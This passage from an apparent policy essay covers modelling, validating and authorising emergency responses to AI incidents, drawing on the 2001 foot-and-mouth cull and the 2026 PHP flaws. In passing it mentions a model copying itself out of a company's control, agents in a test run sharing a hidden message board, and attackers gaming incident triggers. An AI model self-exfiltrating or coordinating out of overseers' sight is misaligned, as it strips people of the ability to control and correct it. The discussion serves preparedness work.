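Even a rerun can take too long for an emergency. CODECHECK (2020) published its certificate on 29 May, more than ten weeks after the projections. The university's mathematics department, DAMTP, reran all the simulations on a high-performance computer. *CODECHECK certificate 2020-011* (Eglen, 2020) reports that a rerun for another of Imperial's Covid papers took several hours of computing, and a CODECHECK report on a model from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gives several days. Outsiders often can't attempt a rerun because the code isn't public. *A Systematic Review of Spatial Epidemiological Modeling Approaches* found open code for only 33 of 109 Covid studies. A team with only hours could still ask someone else to rerun one headline result on a different computer.

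### How AI risk modellers approach validation

Most quantitative work on AI risk in 2025 and 2026 concerns harm over months or years, not the spread of an incident over an afternoon. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) divide a cyberattack into steps, ask experts how likely each step is to succeed, and combine the answers into an estimate of annual damage. They acknowledge that little data exists on harm caused with AI, which makes such a model hard to test. They say modellers should review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage doesn't rise at all, which is a fair test but takes a long time.

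The expert work is also slow, taking up to a month of part-time effort for each model, so Murray and colleagues tried using an AI system in place of the experts. Its estimates changed in sensible directions when the scenario changed, and stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when it used two similar benchmarks. They closely matched the estimates of only one of two human expert groups. These checks mostly test consistency, so an estimator that was consistently wrong could pass them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses a harder test, comparing AI-generated estimates with the measured success rates of AI agents on security tasks and with forecasts based on simple averages.

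Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop of 22 experts, explain that these models can't yet be fully validated because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. They suggest testing parts of a model instead, for instance by comparing one estimate with the results of a controlled trial of how much AI helps novice hackers. They also recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and updating the model when that evidence changes. An incident team could keep the same record on one page and add an observation that would disprove each assumption.

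Another proposal, *Admissibility Alignment* (2026), requires modellers to report what their simulator assumes and how they calibrated it. If the calibration is weak, they must present the results as bounds under stated assumptions, not as real-world frequencies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calibrates a model of cyber risk using public incident data and tests in simulated networks. These data tie the model to evidence but can't also serve as an independent test of it.

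*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, separates tests that people often confuse. A monitor could pass a test of predicting a system's visible behaviour on data it has not seen, but still fail a test of detecting a hidden problem that the testers created on purpose, such as degraded data or a less robust AI model.

Incident models should be easier to test than annual ones in one respect. They forecast the next few hours, so a team can check the forecasts the same day.

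### Rehearsals and logs

An organisation can practise most of these checks before an incident. It could release a harmless marker that passes between agents in a test network, and record when and how each agent picks it up. The modellers would see only late and incomplete reports. Afterwards, the organisers could compare the modellers' estimates of the marker's growth, routes and the best action with the truth, and see how long each check took. This exercise is inferred from the tests above and is not an established procedure.

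New Zealand has prepared its tools for analysing animal disease in advance. *Real-Time Standard Analysis of Disease Investigation (SADI)* (Bingham, Wada and colleagues, 2020) describes a web-based toolbox for examining how disease spreads and how control measures affect it, in close to real time. In Britain in 2001, outside modellers had to ask for the ministry's data after the epidemic had begun. An AI company could sign data-sharing agreements with a second modelling team before an emergency. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

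The checks also need logs. To correct for delay, a team needs the times of each compromise, its first alert and its confirmed report. To trace how compromises spread, the team needs to know which agents exchanged messages, shared files or passwords, or gave one another tasks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording message histories, connected systems, tool use, and what agents read from and write to memory. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds system documentation and the agents' written reasoning, which public incident databases usually lack.

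Even detailed logs can give the wrong order of events. Pustozerova and colleagues warn of inconsistent clocks in systems that run in parallel. If two machines' clocks differ by ten minutes and a compromise spreads from one to the other in five, the second machine can appear to have infected the first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that the memory systems that agents now use may not let investigators trace what happened, and that logging users' data raises privacy concerns.

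European law requires organisations to keep some AI logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues think this may be too short to catch a compromise planted gradually. They also warn that attackers may target the reporting system itself. An organisation should therefore copy its logs to a place where its agents can't change them, and check before an incident that the modellers can read them there.

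## Choosing and authorising action on an uncertain model

A team that has checked its model may still be able to tell officials only that a serious incident is possible. The officials must then decide whether that possibility justifies an action that is sure to cause harm.

### The decision rule

Suppose that suspending a service costs £20 million. If a large incident is coming, the suspension would prevent £200 million of harm. (All the costs in this example are invented.) On average, suspension is worthwhile if

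chance of the incident × harm prevented > cost of suspension

The threshold is therefore £20 million / £200 million, or 10%. At a 5% chance, the suspension prevents £10 million of harm on average, which is less than the £20 million it costs. At 30%, it prevents £60 million. Officials only need to know whether the chance is above 10%, so the modellers shouldn't spend an hour working out whether it is 30% or 60%.

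Decision-makers should count only the harm an action would prevent beyond what the best milder action would prevent. If isolating only the known compromised systems would prevent £120 million of harm, suspending the whole service would prevent only £80 million more, and the threshold rises to 25%. In March 2001 ministers mainly compared slow slaughter with the full 24/48-hour policy, which did not show how much the neighbour cull added.

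Waiting makes the action less useful when harm is growing. Suppose a real incident has already done £10 million of harm, and the total doubles every three hours until it reaches £210 million, when engineers repair the flaw. Suspension now would prevent £200 million of further harm. Suspension after six hours would prevent £170 million, and after 12 hours only £50 million.

But waiting can also bring information. Suppose investigators will know for certain within three hours whether the incident is real. If it is, waiting adds £10 million of harm. If it isn't, waiting saves the £20 million cost of a needless suspension. Acting at once is then better only if

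chance × 10 > (1 − chance) × 20

which requires a chance above 67%. The 10% bar applies when no useful information is on its way. If the investigation is informative but unreliable, the bar is somewhere between the two.

Officials need a much lower probability to justify an action they can reverse. Suppose they can lift the suspension as soon as investigators clear the service, so that a false alarm costs £2 million instead of £20 million. The table shows how high the probability must be for acting at once to be better than waiting three hours for the answer.

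| Type of suspension | Harm doubles every three hours | Harm doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| Costs £20 million once it begins | 67% | 22% |
| Costs £2 million if lifted after three hours | 17% | 3% |

Slaughter belongs in the top row and many suspensions of AI services belong in the bottom row, so officials can reasonably order those suspensions on much weaker evidence than they would need for slaughter.

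Sometimes experts can't agree on the chance that an incident is real. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making, in which planners test each action against hundreds of plausible futures and look for an action that does acceptably in many of them. This can help people who disagree about the odds to agree on an action, but the result depends on which futures the planners include. A crude version would be to choose the action whose worst mistake would cost least. A needless suspension wastes £20 million, while failing to suspend during a real incident loses £180 million, so planners using this version would always suspend, even if the chance of a real incident were one in a million.

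### Acting early and wide

The case for early action is strong when known cases lag behind actual ones. In 2001 the disease reached an estimated 62 farms in the three days between confirmation and the ban on livestock movements. This is better evidence for acting early than any from the contiguous cull, and the government could lift a movement ban.

AI may leave even less time to act. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a researcher's warning that with AI, "exploitation may happen instantly, on a large scale". Google has also warned, in a report described in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), that attackers can use AI to work out which flaw a security patch repairs. Publishing a fix can therefore put everyone who has not yet installed it in greater danger.

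Over-reaction can still be expensive. Suppose a company has ten alarms a year, each with a 2% chance of being real. Suspending the service every time costs £200 million and prevents an average of £40 million of harm, although each suspension may look prudent at the time. Mengesha warns that false alarms also erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards. In Devon in 2001, the slaughter of healthy cattle turned even some local vets against the policy.

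A wide action can do more harm than the sum of what its parts would do separately. If one payment company suspends its service, shops can switch to another, but if every payment company does so at once, many shops can't trade. The action may also harm people whom the decision-maker overlooks, such as the owners of tourism businesses that lost trade in 2001.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Website operators had to weigh these arguments in October 2026, after AI agents helped researchers find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. An attacker could use the flaws to run code on a server without logging in. *Some websites go dark as operators address an AI-detected flaw* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI had led a coalition that worked on the problem for two months. Details leaked before PHP's developers released their fixes on 21 October.

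The FBI advised operators to take their sites offline if they couldn't update them immediately. The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline, and the BBC and local authorities also took precautions (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*). Reuters' *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) describes similar closures by the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the affected sites.

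Attackers had already begun trying to exploit the flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding of an attempt on 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the security firm's decoy servers received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes came out. But over 48 hours those decoys recorded attempts from only nine internet addresses. Late that month, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale attacks.

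By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security profession had overreacted. The lack of mass attacks can't settle that, because the closures and quick updates may have prevented them. Researchers have the same difficulty judging the contiguous cull. For PHP2Shell, though, sites that stayed online without the fix offer a partial comparison, since the same attackers could reach them. If attackers broke into few of those sites, closing the others probably prevented little. OffSeq later reported that attackers had compromised network equipment made by Palo Alto Networks and that millions of servers were still vulnerable.

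Closing was probably a sound decision for many sites, given what their operators knew. If six hours offline would cost a news site £50,000 and a break-in would cost it £5 million, closing is justified when the chance that staying open would lead to a break-in is above 1%. The site can also reopen as soon as its staff install the fix. The threshold is higher for a site that people need urgently, such as one that handles applications for emergency housing.

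The FBI's advice was also narrower than the contiguous cull, because an operator who could update at once had no reason to close. Farmers next to infected premises had no comparable way to avoid the cull until the government relaxed the policy in late April.

### The National Security Agency outage

Emergency repairs can themselves cause harm. On 17 November 2026, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified messages went down. The agency said this happened during "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to patching after the PHP alert and said the patching had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agreed with Clayton. Both accounts could be true, since staff may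 have installed the patches during scheduled maintenance.

The NSA closed its headquarters to most employees that evening. Matishak (2026) reported in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that the agency then staggered arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network. An unnamed source told him that classified work was continuing unimpeded. The disruption lasted three days, according to Matishak (2026) in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*.

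The outage came almost four weeks after PHP's developers released the fixes, so it's unclear how much haste contributed, but it shows that a system may not restart when its operators expect it to. Suppose a suspended service has a 5% chance of failing to restart properly, which would cost another £40 million. This raises the average cost of a false alarm by £2 million, to £4 million. If harm doubles every three hours, the probability needed to justify acting at once then rises from 17% to 29%. An organisation can estimate the chance of a failed restart by practising restarts before an emergency.

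### Learning from the first actions

In adaptive management, officials choose their early actions partly to learn from the results. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* proposes this approach for disease outbreaks, where experts disagree about which measure will work and can't resolve the disagreement with existing data.

Take again the two models of a computer compromise, one in which it spreads mostly through stolen passwords and one in which it spreads mostly through messages. Resetting passwords or blocking messages shrinks the outbreak only if it targets the main route. Suppose the two models are equally likely, and 100 compromised systems are spread evenly across ten groups that have no contact with one another.

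If responders use one measure everywhere, about 86 systems will be compromised after three hours if they choose correctly and about 157 if they choose wrongly, an average of about 121. If they instead reset passwords in five groups and block messages in the other five, about 121 will be compromised whichever model is right. Splitting the groups therefore leaves no more systems compromised on average, and the responders can then extend the better measure to all ten groups. If they do, about 86 systems will be compromised after ten hours, compared with an average of 255 if they had chosen one measure and kept to it.

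Responders who used one measure everywhere could also change course if cases kept rising. But if cases fell, they wouldn't know whether the measure had caused the fall. If responders draw lots to decide which groups get which measure, other causes are likely to affect both sets of groups about equally.

This approach doesn't work if the groups infect one another or if reports take days to arrive. It is most useful when using both measures everywhere would do serious harm. When doing so would cause little harm, responders should use both everywhere rather than leave a hospital with weaker protection to get a better comparison.

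### Who could decide

The company that runs an AI system can usually suspend it fastest, and it has the best data. Mengesha finds that the leading developers' safety policies have clear internal triggers, name the people who decide, and commit the company to withholding a model that lacks the required safeguards. But the policies concentrate on prevention and don't cover what to do in less clear-cut cases, such as when a model copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself. Mengesha expects that in a crisis, organisations would have their most important conversations with each other either for the first time or without knowing how the others reason.

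A company may also require too high a probability of harm before it acts, because other people bear much of that harm. If £150 million of the £200 million would fall on outsiders, a company that counted only its own losses would require a 40% chance of the harm before spending £20 million on a suspension. The company's staff can also misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's did in June 2026 when they let a test run continue after finding its agents' message board.

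Officials outside the company may not hear about an incident in time to correct such a mistake. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares reporting deadlines in several places. The last column shows how many times an incident could double before each deadline if it doubled every three hours.

| Rule | Incident | Deadline | Doublings |
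|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 8 |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days | 16 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | 24 |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | Five days | 40 |

Eight doublings would multiply cases by 256, and few incidents could double 16 times before running out of systems to reach. These deadlines therefore suit investigation and later coordination better than the first decision, although a company can report sooner. The California law took effect in January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with binding obligations under the AI Act.

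Many governments lack even such arrangements. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It used public information up to August 2026, so it may have missed confidential arrangements.

A duty to report also doesn't give officials the power to stop anything. Members of the US Congress have proposed letting the federal government block dangerous AI models, but Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026. If thousands of companies already use a model, officials would need the power to suspend the service or restrict what it can do, because blocking its release would come too late. During the PHP emergency, the British government could order its own departments to take sites down, while the FBI relied on advice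 to private operators.

China has gone further in planning for AI emergencies. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for providers of generative AI, with four severity levels and procedures for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, because existing rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. Using the same four stages for AI and natural disasters should help agencies work together, but officials still need to know which AI services they can suspend and what evidence they need to do so.

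### Access to company data

In March 2001 outside modellers waited up to a week for the ministry to agree to share its records. An AI emergency could be over before a negotiation that long had finished. Governments and companies could agree in advance on two levels of access. Officials would get hourly counts of known, suspected and cleared cases, and a small vetted team would get the detailed logs.

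Companies have good reasons to resist open-ended access. Logs can contain customers' private data, reveal weaknesses to attackers and become evidence in a lawsuit. An agreement should therefore limit who can read the logs, for what purpose and for how long. The EU code already removes one deterrent to reporting serious incidents, since it does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. Governments also need to share information with companies. The priorities described by Gekker and colleagues include sharing classified intelligence about threats, because AI companies may otherwise not recognise an attack that officials have seen elsewhere.

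The agreement should also cover information about systems that turn out to be healthy, because the lack of such information about culled farms made the 2001 cull hard to evaluate. After a wide suspension, investigators could examine a random sample of the affected systems. If they checked 100 and found none compromised, the true share of compromised systems would probably be below 3%, and officials would have good reason to narrow the suspension.

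### What to settle before an incident

**Triggers.** In 2001 the government took a month to open its crisis committee. A trigger set in advance would have forced an earlier decision. Mengesha proposes a public registry where AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for what they will do if a particular event occurs. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

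Fixed triggers can misfire, and an attacker who knows them could stay just below the threshold, or cross it deliberately to make a company shut down its own service. A trigger should therefore start only a short, reversible action automatically and leave anything more drastic to a named official. For example, if an incident appears to be doubling in under three hours, the trigger could isolate the affected group for three hours. This works only if operators can stop the system. The Singapore Consensus, an agenda for AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), includes interruptibility among ten principles for managing AI agents.

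**Legal powers.** In 2001 it was unclear whether the law let ministers slaughter every herd on a neighbouring farm, and the most damaging ruling against the government came after most of the animals had been killed. An emergency law for AI should specify whether officials may suspend a system that shows no sign of compromise, and what link to a compromised system would justify doing so. Sharing a password with a compromised system is a much stronger reason than using the same cloud provider. Owners should also have access to a judge within a day or two after a suspension begins, to limit how long a mistaken one could last.

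**Expiry dates.** The government relaxed the contiguous cull only after a month, amid publicity about a surviving calf. If the cull order had expired after two weeks, ministers would have had to justify it again in early April, when cases had begun to fall. An order to suspend an AI service could lapse after six hours unless an official renewed it with written reasons and new data. The main danger of an expiry date is that containment ends too soon, as it did when OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Officials should be able to renew an order if investigators haven't shown that the original route of spread is closed.

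**Compensation.** In 2001 the government paid farmers for slaughtered animals, but those payments did not cover the larger losses of tourism businesses. Promising compensation in advance puts more of an action's cost into the government's budget, which gives officials a reason to count it. The promise could also make owners less likely to resist. If the payments were too generous, companies might take less care over security, so the government could pay in full only for systems that investigators later found to be clean and properly maintained. Owners would have to provide logs to make a claim, and those logs would also help investigators find out how many suspended systems were healthy.

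In 2001 King publicly called for a wider cull before his Science Group had met to examine the idea. A named dissenting adviser would see the same data as the modellers and have perhaps half an hour to write the best case against the proposed action. The adviser would also specify an observation that would show the action to be unnecessary. The decision-maker would have to reply in writing but could still go ahead.

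The role could become a formality if the adviser had no real doubts, so it should go to someone with relevant experience who disagrees with the proposal. The adviser should also challenge decisions to wait. For example, when the agriculture minister said on 11 March 2001 that the disease was under control, an adviser with access to the case records could have pointed out that the number of infected farms was still rising fast.
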